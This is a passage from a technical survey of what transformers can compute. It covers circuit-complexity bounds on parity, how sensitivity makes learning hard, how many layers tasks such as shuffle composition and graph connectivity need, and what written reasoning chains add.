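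For greater depths, the proof fixes most of the input bits at random. A single 1 determines the output of an OR gate, as a single 0 does for an AND gate, so the random bits determine the output of most gates with many inputs. The circuit loses one level after another until its output depends on hardly any of the free bits, whereas parity still depends on all of them. Håstad later showed that a circuit of depth *k* needs size exponential in *n*^(1/(*k* − 1)) to compute parity.

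Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, applied the idea of fixing bits to transformers with hard attention. A layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which are separate attention operations that run side by side. With hard attention, each head copies the vector from the one position with the highest score instead of averaging over positions. The proof removes the layers one at a time:

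1. Take a head in the first layer at position *i*. Its score for position *j* depends only on what is at *i* and *j*. For each possible symbol at *i*, rank all positions by the highest score they could reach.
2. Fix the bit at a position near the top of the ranking to the value that gives it this highest score. No position further down can now win, so the head's output depends on only a few bits.
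3. Do the same for every head at every position. One fixed bit can serve many heads. For the heads that remain, Hahn fixes a small share of the bits at random and proves that some choice works for all of them at once.
4. Each first-layer vector now depends on a bounded number of bits. Treat these vectors as the new input and repeat the procedure for the next layer.

One can fix 10% of the bits (or any other share above zero) so that the output depends on at most *c* of the remaining bits, where *c* does not grow with the string length *n*. On a long string, most of the remaining bits therefore have no effect on the model's answer, although flipping any of them changes the parity. The model is thus right on exactly half of the strings that match the fixed bits. The proof holds for any weights, activation functions and precision, but it requires hard attention.

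For softmax attention, which real models use, Hahn proved the weaker result that, with fixed weights, changing one symbol moves the final vector by only O(1/*n*). The model's confidence must therefore approach chance as strings get longer, but the answer it rates as slightly more likely could still always be right.

### Two layers that count

Parity is in TC⁰ because threshold gates can count. Let *T*ₜ be 1 if the string has at least *t* ones, and 0 otherwise. The parity is then *T*₁ − *T*₂ + *T*₃ − *T*₄ and so on. For a string of five bits with three ones, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the count is odd. For a string of *n* bits, the circuit uses *n* threshold gates and a few more levels to combine them, and its depth is the same for every *n*.

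Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, turned a similar idea into a transformer with two layers, two heads and vectors of nine numbers. A start marker occupies position 0, so a string of *n* − 1 bits takes up *n* positions with the marker. Each position *i* carries the number *i*/*n* and a sign, +1 if *i* is even and −1 if *i* is odd. Let *k* be the number of ones in the string.

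1. The first attention layer gives all positions equal weight. Its average contains *k*/*n*, the share of ones, and 1/*n*, the share of start markers.
2. The feed-forward network at position *i* computes [max(0, *k* − *i* − 1) − 2 max(0, *k* − *i*) + max(0, *k* − *i* + 1)] / *n*. This equals 1/*n* at position *k* and 0 everywhere else, so it marks the position whose number is the count.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions. Both average the mark, and the model subtracts the second average from the first. The result is positive if *k* is odd and negative if *k* is even.

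The string 10110 has three ones, so the mark is at position 3, which is odd. For even *n*, the size of the result is 2 tanh(*c*)/*n*², where *c* sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. With *n* = 6 and *c* = 1, this is 0.042, and the model gives a 51% probability that the count is odd. Chiang and Cholak ran the construction on strings of up to 1,000 bits. It was always right, but its confidence fell as the strings got longer, as Hahn's bound requires. Layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size, can restore the confidence at every length, but only without the small constant ε that software adds to avoid dividing by zero.

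These steps need only O(log *n*) bits of precision, so limited expressiveness does not explain a model's failure on parity at that precision. At constant precision, the AC⁰ bound from the previous section still rules parity out.

A weakness of the construction is that it uses the number *i*/*n*, which changes at every position whenever the input length changes. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removes this number but needs a third layer. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a four-layer version that uses softmax, needs no layer normalization and still works if each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in language models. This version is closer to standard practice, but some of the numbers that encode positions grow at least as fast as *n*¹⁰, which is 10³⁰ for a string of 1,000 bits.

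### Sensitivity

Chiang and Cholak also tried to train a transformer on parity. They gave it the same numbers of layers and heads and the same position encodings as their solution, with slightly larger vectors. It did not learn the task under these or many other settings. They then varied only the weight that computes *k*/*n* in the exact solution. The loss, which measures the model's error, oscillated rapidly on both sides of the correct value, because small changes to this weight reverse the answer. In a string with 500 ones, raising the weight by 0.2% changes the count to 501 and reverses the answer, and raising it by 0.4% reverses the answer again. Training follows the local slope of the loss, which here is almost no guide to where the solution lies.

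Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that the problem extends beyond this construction. The sensitivity of a function *f* at a string *x* is the number of bits in *x* that change *f*(*x*) when flipped individually. The average sensitivity, as(*f*), is the mean over all 2ⁿ strings of length *n*. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity has average sensitivity *n*, the largest possible value.

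For majority (are more than half of the bits 1?), flipping a bit can change the answer only if the string is nearly tied between ones and zeros. With 5 bits, the 20 strings with two or three ones have sensitivity 3 and the other 12 have sensitivity 0, so the average sensitivity is 60/32, or about 1.9. In general, about 1/√*n* of all strings are nearly tied, and flipping any of about half the bits in such a string changes the answer, so the average grows as √*n*. With 101 bits, it is about 8 for majority and 101 for parity.

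This measure also gives the minimum depth for parity. Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that the output of a one-layer transformer is determined by a fixed number of polynomial inequalities in the input bits. Such functions have an average sensitivity of at most √*n* times a power of log *n*, so one layer cannot compute parity, but two layers can.

### Why the solutions are isolated

Hahn and Rofin start from the fact that softmax attention usually dilutes each bit to about 1/*n* of an average. For one flipped bit to reverse the output, something later in the network has to amplify the difference. Large weights can do this. Layer normalization can too, because it divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries, and the quotient is huge when the entries are nearly equal. Hahn and Rofin call the combined magnification over all layers the blowup, and prove that

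*C* · E[Blowup²] ≥ as(*f*) / √(*n* log *n*) − *H*/*n*

where *C* grows with the size of the weights, *H* is the number of heads and E is the average over all strings. For parity the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √*n*, so longer strings require larger weights or a larger blowup. For majority it does not grow.

A large blowup occurs only if the *d* entries of some vector are almost exactly equal, and adding a small random number to each entry nearly always destroys this near-equality. The blowup and the sensitivity then both fall, and the network computes a different function.

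The main theorem makes this precise for transformers whose width *d* is more than 12 times their number of layers, as it is in typical language models. If the outputs are +1 and −1 and the weights are moved a distance ρ in a random direction, then on long strings the average squared change in the output is at least as(*f*)/*n*, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the width. For parity this bound is close to 1, the error of a model that outputs 0 for every string. The bound holds however small ρ is, if the strings are long enough. For majority, as(*f*)/*n* tends to 0, so the theorem implies no such fragility.

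Weights that compute parity are therefore isolated points, surrounded by much worse weights. A model whose weights are close to an exact solution can thus be right on short strings but fail on long ones because the match is not exact. Hahn and Rofin offer this as the explanation for poor length generalization on parity. They derive it from the theorem and do not test it by training on short strings and evaluating on longer ones.

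The theorem describes the loss around a solution but does not directly describe the path that training takes. It covers transformers in which every position attends to all others. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the same limits apply to language models, whose positions attend only backwards. The theorem also assumes that *C* stays bounded, so it does not cover the four-layer construction of 2026, whose position encodings grow with length.

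### What the trained models show

Hahn and Rofin trained transformers with two layers, two heads and a width of 128 on four functions. They trained each model on strings of a single length, between 4 and 30 bits, and trained ten models from different random starts for each function and length. They discarded runs that did not reach a low error. For the rest, they measured sharpness, the average squared change in the output after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights.

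| Function | Average sensitivity | Rise in sharpness per extra bit |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | *n* | 0.050 |
| Majority | about 0.8√*n* | 0.0018 |
| First bit of the string | 1 | 0.00006 |
| Mean of the bits | 1/*n* | none detectable |

Sharpness rose 28 times as fast for parity as for majority, and at 30 bits it was already near the theoretical limit of 1. In 39 successful runs at 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the loss suddenly dropped. When the models instead wrote out the parity of each prefix in turn, sharpness stayed low even at about 300 bits.

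These figures describe the solutions that training found but don't measure how often it found one. On how often training succeeds, Hahn and Rofin say only that training comparable models on parity was not feasible at the greater lengths they tried for the other functions. The successful runs show that models can learn parity through training at a fixed, modest length. Each run used about 10 million random strings, but there are over a billion 30-bit strings, so a model that succeeded at that length had not just memorized them all.

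*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work showing that trained transformers compute parity by memorizing, in the feed-forward network, which counts are odd. As a function of the count, the network's output must rise and fall once for every two additional 1s, so the curve becomes more jagged as strings get longer. This memorization doesn't determine the output for counts larger than those in training.

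In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin tested which functions transformers tend to learn. They drew random functions on 10 bits, trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and then had it label all of them. The function it had learned was less sensitive on average than the original, especially after training on few strings. New transformers that fitted the learned function also had lower sharpness than those that fitted the original. Where the training data left the answer open, then, the models tended toward less sensitive functions. This bias works against learning parity, which has the highest possible sensitivity.

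Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, count the strings with sensitivity 0, meaning that flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Among strings of length *n*, parity has none and majority has almost 2ⁿ. They prove that, with probability 1, a transformer with *L* layers, width *D* and random weights has at least *n* to the power (*D* − 1)/(2*L*) − 5 such strings at every sufficiently large *n*. The weights that compute parity at all lengths therefore take up zero volume in parameter space. In their experiments, transformers learned majority reliably, but those trained on parity did not reach the right pattern of sensitivities.

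This theorem has less bearing on practice than it seems to. It also excludes the function that returns the first bit, which the same team's transformers learned reliably at moderate lengths. For *D* = 128 and *L* = 2, the bound has no effect until *n* passes 205, because before then it exceeds 2ⁿ, the total number of strings. The theorem also counts an answer as correct only if the output clears a fixed margin. With the constant ε that real software uses, this criterion rules out every function whose answer ever changes, including majority, on long enough strings. Zero volume means only that random weights never give a solution. Training does not pick weights at random, and Kövér and colleagues accept that they have not proved the link from random to trained models.

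### Failure on long strings as evidence about depth

Two layers are enough to compute parity, so a transformer that fits short strings and fails on long ones does not necessarily lack depth. The theorem that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity doesn't explain the failure either. These circuits also cannot compute majority, so if that limit were the cause, transformers should fail on majority as well. Yet *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that they learn majority and generalize to longer strings. The paper compares the predictions of seven theories with the behaviour of trained models. Predictions that a task is hard were right much more often than predictions that a task is easy, but a right prediction can come with a wrong explanation. On parity, the paper's transformers did not fit even the training data, which suggests an obstacle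 in optimization.

Another explanation concerns which programs a transformer can run the same way at every length. C-RASP, a small language for writing such programs, combines information across positions by counting how many earlier positions meet a condition. Majority has a C-RASP program because it only requires comparing two counts. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) predicts that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have a C-RASP program, and shows that parity has none. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), transformers can represent tasks outside C-RASP, but longer inputs then require a larger model or larger weights, which training that favours simple solutions will not produce. This fits the growth in weights or blowup that Hahn and Rofin prove for parity. C-RASP does not fully predict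 which tasks generalize, since Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers that generalized on a retrieval task classed as hard under C-RASP.

The same doubt applies to other tasks that people use to demonstrate a lack of depth. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that multiplication and finding a median are in TC⁰, yet their average sensitivity grows in proportion to input length. Composing shuffles of five objects has this property too, because replacing any one shuffle with a different one changes the result. Lack of depth and high sensitivity therefore both predict that transformers will fail on long sequences of shuffles, and we cannot tell from the failure alone which is responsible.

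Comparing addition modulo 60 with composition of the 60 shuffles in A₅ could separate the effects of high sensitivity and limited depth. Both tasks have 60 possible states, and changing one number in the addition always changes the total, but constant-depth threshold circuits can do the addition. If transformers of the same size handled long additions and failed on equally long sequences of shuffles, high sensitivity alone could not explain the difference. The number of layers that training needs is weaker evidence, since Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal found that it grew with length even for a composition problem with a constant-depth solution.

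The evidence that a model fails because it lacks depth would be stronger if the failure persisted across random starts, optimizers, amounts of data and position encodings, and if adding layers at the same input length fixed it but adding width did not. Altabaa and colleagues found that position encodings strongly affect length generalization, and that different tasks need different ones. If a new encoding fixes the failure without adding layers, the model already had enough depth. Weights set by hand, as in Chiang and Cholak's construction, would also show that the depth is sufficient. Showing that a model lacks depth requires a proof that no weights work at the given depth, width, precision and input length.

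## How many layers a given problem size needs, and why width does not replace them

If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, every fixed-depth transformer fails on long enough sequences of shuffles, but the circuit bounds do not give the length at which it fails. Explicit constructions give part of the answer by showing problem sizes that a model of a given depth can solve with suitable weights. For shuffles and for paths in graphs, the number of layers they need grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. A few extra layers therefore let a model solve much larger problems, whereas the known ways of using extra width instead soon require impractically large widths. There are almost no proofs that a model of realistic depth must fail at a particular practical size.

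### Combining neighbours in pairs

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses the pairing method for shuffles to build a transformer that recognizes any regular language. In the machine that recognizes the language, each token acts as a function from the current state to the next, and a block of tokens acts as the composition of their functions. Each active position in the transformer holds the function of one block. In each round, attention fetches the function of the neighbouring block, the feed-forward network combines the two, and half of the active positions stay active, now holding functions for blocks twice as long. After log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up, one position holds the function of the whole string of *n* tokens.

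Each round takes four layers and the remaining work takes five, so the total is 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5. By this formula, a sequence of 5 shuffles needs 17 layers and a sequence of 200 needs 37. The formula also gives the longest string that a model of fixed depth can handle. A model with 32 layers can run six rounds, which cover 2⁶ = 64 tokens, and one with 80 layers can run 18 rounds, which cover 262,144. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it counts fractional rounds, such as 6.75 for 32 layers, although a model can run only whole ones.

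These counts assume that each layer has its own weights. Merrill and Sabharwal also build a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so that one set of weights works at every length. The repeated layers cannot have the current round number built in, so the model must use division to compute which positions are active. This raises the count to 8⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 9. The looped version can handle only up to 4 tokens with 32 layers and up to 256 with 80.

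All these formulas give a number of layers that is enough, but a better construction might need fewer. The models that Merrill and Sabharwal trained on A₅ needed 4.8 more layers for each doubling of the length, close to the four in the construction.

### Doubling the length of paths

Their other construction decides whether a graph with *n* vertices has a path from one given vertex to another, along one-way or two-way edges. Let *A*(*i*, *j*) be true if an edge leads from *i* to *j*. Let *B*ᵣ(*i*, *j*) be true if a path of at most 2ʳ edges leads from *i* to *j*, and let *C*ᵣ(*i*, *k*, *j*) be true if such a path passes through *k*, with at most 2ʳ⁻¹ edges on either side. The model computes them in turn:

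*B*₀(*i*, *j*) = *A*(*i*, *j*) or *i* = *j*

*C*ᵣ₊₁(*i*, *k*, *j*) = *B*ᵣ(*i*, *k*) and *B*ᵣ(*k*, *j*)

*B*ᵣ₊₁(*i*, *j*) = *C*ᵣ₊₁(*i*, *k*, *j*) for at least one *k*

Suppose the edges are 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 4→5. The first round finds the two-edge paths, including 1 to 3 and 3 to 5. The second round joins these two at vertex 3 and finds the path from 1 to 5.

The input lists the graph as *n*² tokens, one for each possible edge, followed by *n*³ filler tokens, which have no content but give the model extra positions to compute in. Each filler token stands for one triple (*i*, *k*, *j*). In one layer, it fetches two values of *B* and computes *C*. In the next layer, the position for (*i*, *j*) attends to all its triples and computes the new *B*. Each round therefore takes two layers. Another 18 layers are needed, mostly to work out which pair or triple each position stands for, so the total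 is 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉.

With 32 layers the model has seven rounds, enough for a graph of 128 vertices, and with 80 layers it has 31 rounds, enough for 2.1 billion. But the number of filler tokens it needs grows as the cube of the number of vertices, to about 2.1 million for 128 vertices and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. A text of one million tokens has room for only 99 vertices, which 32 layers already cover, so this construction is limited by the space for parallel work rather than by depth. The model also differs from a standard language model because some of its attention heads can see the whole text, not just the earlier part.

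### What extra width can do

Instead of adding rounds, a model could combine more shuffles in each round. One way is to give the feed-forward network a unit for every route that an object can take through the five places. Two shuffles allow 5³ = 125 routes, because each route has a start, a middle and an end, and *k* shuffles allow 5ᵏ⁺¹. For a sequence of 64 shuffles, the choices are:

| Shuffles combined at once | Rounds | Units for each combination |
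|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 125 |
| 4 | 3 | 3,125 |
| 8 | 2 | about 2 million |
| 64 | 1 | about 3 × 10⁴⁵ |

The first step down the table requires few extra units. If a round that combined four shuffles still took four layers, a model with 32 layers could handle 4⁶ = 4,096 shuffles instead of 64, so real models are not limited to 64. Further steps quickly become impossible. To handle *n* shuffles in a fixed number of rounds *r*, each round has to combine about *n*^(1/*r*) shuffles. The number of units needed grows exponentially with *n*^(1/*r*), which is faster than any polynomial in *n*.

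Merrill and Sabharwal prove a limit on width that applies to all transformer designs. If the depth is fixed and the width grows polynomially with *n*, the transformer still computes only functions in TC⁰, provided that a program with logarithmic memory can compute the weights for each *n*. Adding polynomially many filler tokens does not change this. A wider layer needs a circuit with more gates but no more depth. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds the same limit when precision also grows polynomially, and the smaller class AC⁰ when precision is constant. The extra width and precision only add space for intermediate values.

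If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a model of fixed depth needs more than polynomial width to compose shuffle sequences of every length, while a model of fixed width needs only a number of layers that grows logarithmically with the length. This does not rule out that a moderately wide model with a few layers could compose 200 shuffles.

### Composition bounds that need no conjecture

Theorists avoid relying on conjectures about circuits by counting how much information attention can move. Attention in a layer with *H* heads, each producing *d* numbers of *p* bits, delivers about *Hdp* bits to each position. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that one layer cannot reliably compose two functions whose domain is large compared with the layer, but its argument does not extend to more layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) shows that a single attention layer must bring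 on the order of *N*² bits to the output position to choose the next node in a depth-first search of a graph with *N* nodes, whereas two layers can make the choice with about *N* log *N* bits each. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly a million bits for the single layer and 10,000 for each of the two.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first bound of this kind for any fixed number of layers. It applies to decoders, the type of transformer in language models, whose positions attend only to earlier text. The task is to compose *L* functions. For *L* = 3, the prompt lists the tables of three functions in the order *z*₃, *z*₂, *z*₁, then a starting value *i*₀, and finally a query with two numbers, *w*₁ and *w*₂. The model has to compute

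*i*₁ = *z*₁(*i*₀), *i*₂ = *z*₂(*w*₁, *i*₁), *i*₃ = *z*₃(*w*₂, *i*₂)

and output *i*₃. Four layers can do this with one lookup each, because the last position reads *i*₀ in layer 1, *i*₁ in layer 2, *i*₂ in layer 3 and *i*₃ in layer 4. In general, *L* + 1 layers are enough, with a width that grows only as a power of log *n* for a prompt of *n* tokens. Chen and colleagues prove that *L* layers are not enough if

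*Hdp* ≤ *n*^(1/16ᴸ)

for *L* up to roughly log log *n*. Removing a single layer therefore raises the required width from a power of log *n* to a power of *n*.

The doubling trick fails here because of the order of the prompt. A position in the table for *z*₂ cannot compute in advance where its value leads in *z*₃, because that depends on *w*₂, which comes later in the text, and the position cannot attend to later text. In an encoder, every position attends to the whole text, so all entries can do this computation at the same time, and O(log *L*) layers are enough.

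The proof treats the model's computation as a communication game among *L* + 2 players, with one round per layer. *L* players hold one table each, one holds the starting value and one holds the query. In each round, a player sends all its information to the players with earlier parts of the text, and each of them replies with at most 2*Hdp* bits for every token the sender holds, which is enough to carry the sums that attention computes. The players who reply do not keep what they received, because information in a decoder flows only from earlier to later positions. Each player may compute anything within a round, so the bound holds whatever the feed-forward networks do.

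Tables earlier in the prompt are much longer than later ones. A player with a short part of the text receives replies far too short to describe a long table, so many versions of that table lead to the same replies. Chen and colleagues extend this argument round by round. After each round, there is still a large set of versions of the remaining long tables that the later players cannot tell apart, and the intermediate result can still take many values across that set. The later players therefore ask the same next questions for every version, so the next replies reveal little.

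After *L* rounds, the player with the query still cannot distinguish a large set of versions of the longest table. The player gives the same answer for all of them, so it can be right every time only if they agree on every entry the query might reach. Each entry they must agree on leaves fewer possible versions, and the set contains more versions than that allows, so the player gives a wrong answer for at least one.

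This result shows only that a decoder with one layer too few needs much more width. It does not separate TC⁰ from NC¹, because the task is in TC⁰ for every fixed *L*. The proof also depends on each position having no access to later text. Chen and colleagues explain that a similar bound for encoders would imply lower bounds on threshold circuits far stronger than any known today.

The theorem does not apply at practical sizes. A model with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16-bit precision has *Hdp* = 65,536, or 2¹⁶. The theorem applies to a one-layer model of this size only when the prompt has at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens, and to a two-layer model only when the prompt has at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

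Later work has extended the result to other functions and architectures without making it useful for ordinary transformers of realistic size. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) reuses it for a more general function and obtains a polynomially weaker bound. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to models that mix full attention with linear attention, a cheaper kind that carries a running state through the text. It proves that *L* − 1 layers of full attention cannot compose *L* functions, even if 2 to the power 3*L*² linear-attention layers follow each of them. For *L* = 2, that is one full-attention layer followed by 4,096 linear-attention layers. The proof's condition on *Hdp* is even stricter than the original one.

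The limit is much stronger for state-space models. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves that *L* layers can compose *L* + 3 functions, with an error of at most one third, only if *d*²*p* is at least proportional to *N*/*L*³. Here *d* is the size of the state and *N* is the size of the functions' tables. The requirement grows in proportion to *N* rather than to a tiny power of *N*, so it could matter for inputs that people use.

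Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, prove another kind of limit without relying on a conjecture. It applies to models whose weights stay the same at every input length. They study strings made of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as aabbbab, which has four blocks. A model with *k* layers, fixed precision outside attention and no position encodings can recognize the strings with exactly *k* + 2 blocks but not those with exactly *k* + 3. Trained models largely followed this pattern. With three layers, accuracy was 100% on five blocks and 37% on six.

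Each extra block requires another layer because of the architecture, not because of the task's serial depth. If the model could compare each letter with the one before it, it could count the places where the letter changes, and a few layers would be enough for any number of blocks. However, Yang and colleagues prove that extra layers also add power with common position encodings.

### Chains of lookups

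A decoder can use doubling when the prompt does not end with a query. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a task in which one hop leads from a token to whatever followed its most recent earlier occurrence. The string baebcabebdea ends in a. The previous a is followed by b, so one hop leads to that b. The b before that one is followed by c, so two hops lead to c.

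A model with ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers, one head and constant width can follow *k* hops, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Every position first finds where one hop leads, then reads the result stored at that destination, which gives two hops. Repeating this read doubles the number of hops each time, so the model doesn't need a separate step for each hop. Sanford and colleagues also trained small models on strings of 100 tokens. Four-layer models learned up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16.

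The matching lower bound rests on a conjecture. Sanford and colleagues show that a network of machines with limited memory can simulate a transformer of *L* layers in O(*L*) rounds of messages. The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is that such machines need on the order of log *N* rounds to tell one ring of *N* nodes from two rings of *N*/2. If this is true, and *k* grows as a power of the text length up to its square root, transformers with width well below *k* need on the order of log *k* layers for *k* hops. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that an unconditional bound for plain chains of lookups appears to remain open, because the functions that Chen and colleagues use take two arguments. Sanford and colleagues also show, without a conjecture, that a recurrent network with fewer than *k* layers needs a width at least on the order of *N*/*k*⁶ for a text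 of *N* tokens.

Transformers can also simulate message-passing machines, which gives a second construction for connectivity in graphs with two-way edges. It needs O(log *D*) layers, where *D* is the largest distance between connected vertices, and no filler tokens. Its width grows as a small power of the number of edges. The problem therefore does not require the *n*³ filler tokens that Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses.

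### Whether real models are deep enough

The table shows that how much the depth limit matters in practice depends on the problem. It may matter little for tracking events, since 80 layers can track 262,144 of them.

| Problem and method | Layers used | Reach of 32 layers | Reach of 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of *k* lookups, by doubling | ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 | 2.1 billion hops | over 10²³ hops |
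| Graph connectivity, with *n*³ filler tokens | 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ | 128 vertices | 2.1 billion vertices |
| Shuffles or any regular language, in pairs | 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 | 64 tokens | 262,144 tokens |
| The same with one looped block | 8⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 9 | 4 tokens | 256 tokens |
| *L* functions with the query last | *L* + 1 | 31 functions | 79 functions |
| Circuit evaluation, level by level | at least one per level | at most 32 levels | at most 80 levels |

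The objection is right for chains of lookups, since any text would end long before it needed all 32 layers. It is also largely right for connectivity, where the model runs out of space for parallel work before it runs out of layers.

For shuffles, the number of events a model can cover grows exponentially with the number of layers free for the task. A language model also needs layers to work out from the text what each event does. All 80 layers of a model would cover 262,144 events, but if half went to other work, the remaining 40 would cover only 256. In a 32-layer model, the remaining 16 would cover only 4 events.

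The objection fails for circuit evaluation. A layer might handle three levels at once, because a gate depends on at most eight wires three levels down, but it can depend on 65,536 wires sixteen levels down, so this soon becomes impractical. A short input can describe a circuit with a few hundred levels, and no known general method evaluates such a circuit in 80 layers of reasonable width. As with circuit evaluation, even polylogarithmic depth is probably not enough for other P-complete problems. Merrill and Sabharwal mention the problem of deciding whether a grammar given in the prompt generates a certain string.

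None of this proves that a 32-layer model fails on any input of practical size. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger kind of circuit bound, which concerns average accuracy. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a model without a chain of thought does no better than guessing on random sequences from A₅ once the sequences are long enough. But that length may depend on the model's depth and size, and in the paper's experiments it rose with the number of layers.

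*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) uses the bound on *Hdp* to predict which benchmarks require written reasoning, and reports large gains from it in mathematics, as predicted. These gains don't test the bound, because it applies only to impossibly long prompts. Written steps could also help for other reasons, such as matching the worked solutions in the training data.

The constructions also limit what we can conclude from a failure to generalize. With suitable width and precision, a 37-layer model can compose 200 shuffles if its weights are set correctly. If such a model is trained on sequences of 5 and fails on 200, training did not find suitable weights. For a 32-layer model, the pairwise construction stops at 64 shuffles and no theorem shows failure at 200, so the same result could mean either that training missed suitable weights or that none exist.

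## What written reasoning steps add: the proofs

When a transformer writes an intermediate result as a token, the next forward pass reads that token at layer 1. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the result's depth to zero, however many operations went into it. The TC⁰ bound still holds for each forward pass, but the passes run in sequence because each one needs the token before it. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an effective depth that grows in proportion to the length of the chain. If one pass through 40 layers corresponds to 763 levels of gates, as estimated earlier, a chain of 1,000 tokens allows up to 763,000 levels.

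### One gate per token

Li and colleagues prove that a transformer that writes about *T* tokens can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can compute, whatever the circuit's depth, for any *T* that is polynomial in the input length *n*. The transformer's number of layers and bits per number stay fixed, and its width grows only as log *n*.

For the proof, number the inputs and gates so that every gate comes after the values it uses. Token *i* of the text will hold value number *i*. The encoding of position *i* stores *i* itself, the type of gate *i* + 1 (AND, OR or NOT), and the numbers of that gate's inputs. The model then writes each token in three steps:

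1. It reads from the encoding of the current position which gate comes next and where its inputs are.
2. Attention fetches the tokens at those positions.
3. The feed-forward network applies the gate to the fetched bits, and the result is the next token.

Take the circuit for "*x*₂ AND NOT *x*₁", with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1:

| Position | Token | Stored instruction for the next token |
|---|---|---|
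| 1 | 0 (the input *x*₁) | None, since the next token is also an input |
| 2 | 1 (the input *x*₂) | NOT of token 1 |
| 3 | 1 (written) | AND of tokens 2 and 3 |
| 4 | 1 (written, the answer) | None |

The prompt is two tokens, 0 and 1. At position 2, attention fetches the first token, *x*₁ = 0, and the feed-forward network turns it into 1, which the model writes as token 3. In the next pass, attention fetches tokens 2 and 3, both of which are 1, and the model writes their AND, also 1. If *x*₁ had been 1, token 3 and the answer would both have been 0.

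The fetch has to be exact even though the numbers have few bits. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* gives a simple way to do this under a slightly looser rounding rule. Each address is a string of *m* signs, and any two addresses differ in at least a third of them. The paper arranges the vectors so that the attention score is 0 if the addresses match and falls with every sign that differs. With 72 signs, every wrong address scores −4 or less. Softmax uses the exponential of the score, and e⁻⁴ is about 0.018. With four binary places, this rounds to zero, so all the weight goes to the right position.

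The length of this chain depends on the circuit's size rather than its depth. A circuit with 200 levels of 100 gates takes 20,000 tokens, even though it is only 200 levels deep. Li and colleagues also prove that more width helps. With polynomial width and O(log *n*) bits of precision, each token can be the output of a whole TC⁰ circuit instead of a single gate. But a token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries only 17 bits, so writing down the values on 100 wires still takes at least six tokens.

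### Logarithmically many tokens

A very short chain adds nothing in theory. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show that a transformer that writes O(log *n*) tokens can solve only problems in L. Li and colleagues tighten this to TC⁰ with a short argument. Suppose that each written token is a single bit. A chain of *T* tokens then has 2ᵀ possible forms, and a circuit can try them all at once:

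1. For each possible chain, build a separate subcircuit with that chain wired in as constants.
2. For each token in the chain, check whether the model would write it after the input and the tokens before it. One check is one forward pass, so a TC⁰ circuit can do it. All the checks run at the same time, because the candidate chain is already complete.
3. Combine the checks with an AND gate. Only the chain that the model would really write passes.
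4. Combine the answers of all the subcircuits with an OR gate, so that the answer of the one consistent chain comes out.

If *T* = *c* log₂ *n*, there are *n*ᶜ chains, so the circuit has polynomial size, and its depth grows by only a few levels. For an input of 1,000 tokens and a chain of 20 bits, the circuit needs about a million subcircuits. Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether logarithmic chains might solve the hardest problems in L. This argument rules that out unless TC⁰ = L. At constant precision, the same argument keeps the model in AC⁰.

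In practice a short chain can still help. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible chains of ten tokens, and no network is wide enough to try them all.

### From linear to polynomial chains

A transformer can recognize any regular language if it writes a chain about as long as the input. Merrill and Sabharwal's model reads the whole input, then writes the state that a finite automaton for the language would reach after each symbol. For 200 shuffles of five objects, it writes 200 tokens, each standing for one of the 120 possible orders, and then one more for the answer. Each order depends only on the previous order and the next shuffle. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no fixed-depth transformer can do this task at every length without a chain.

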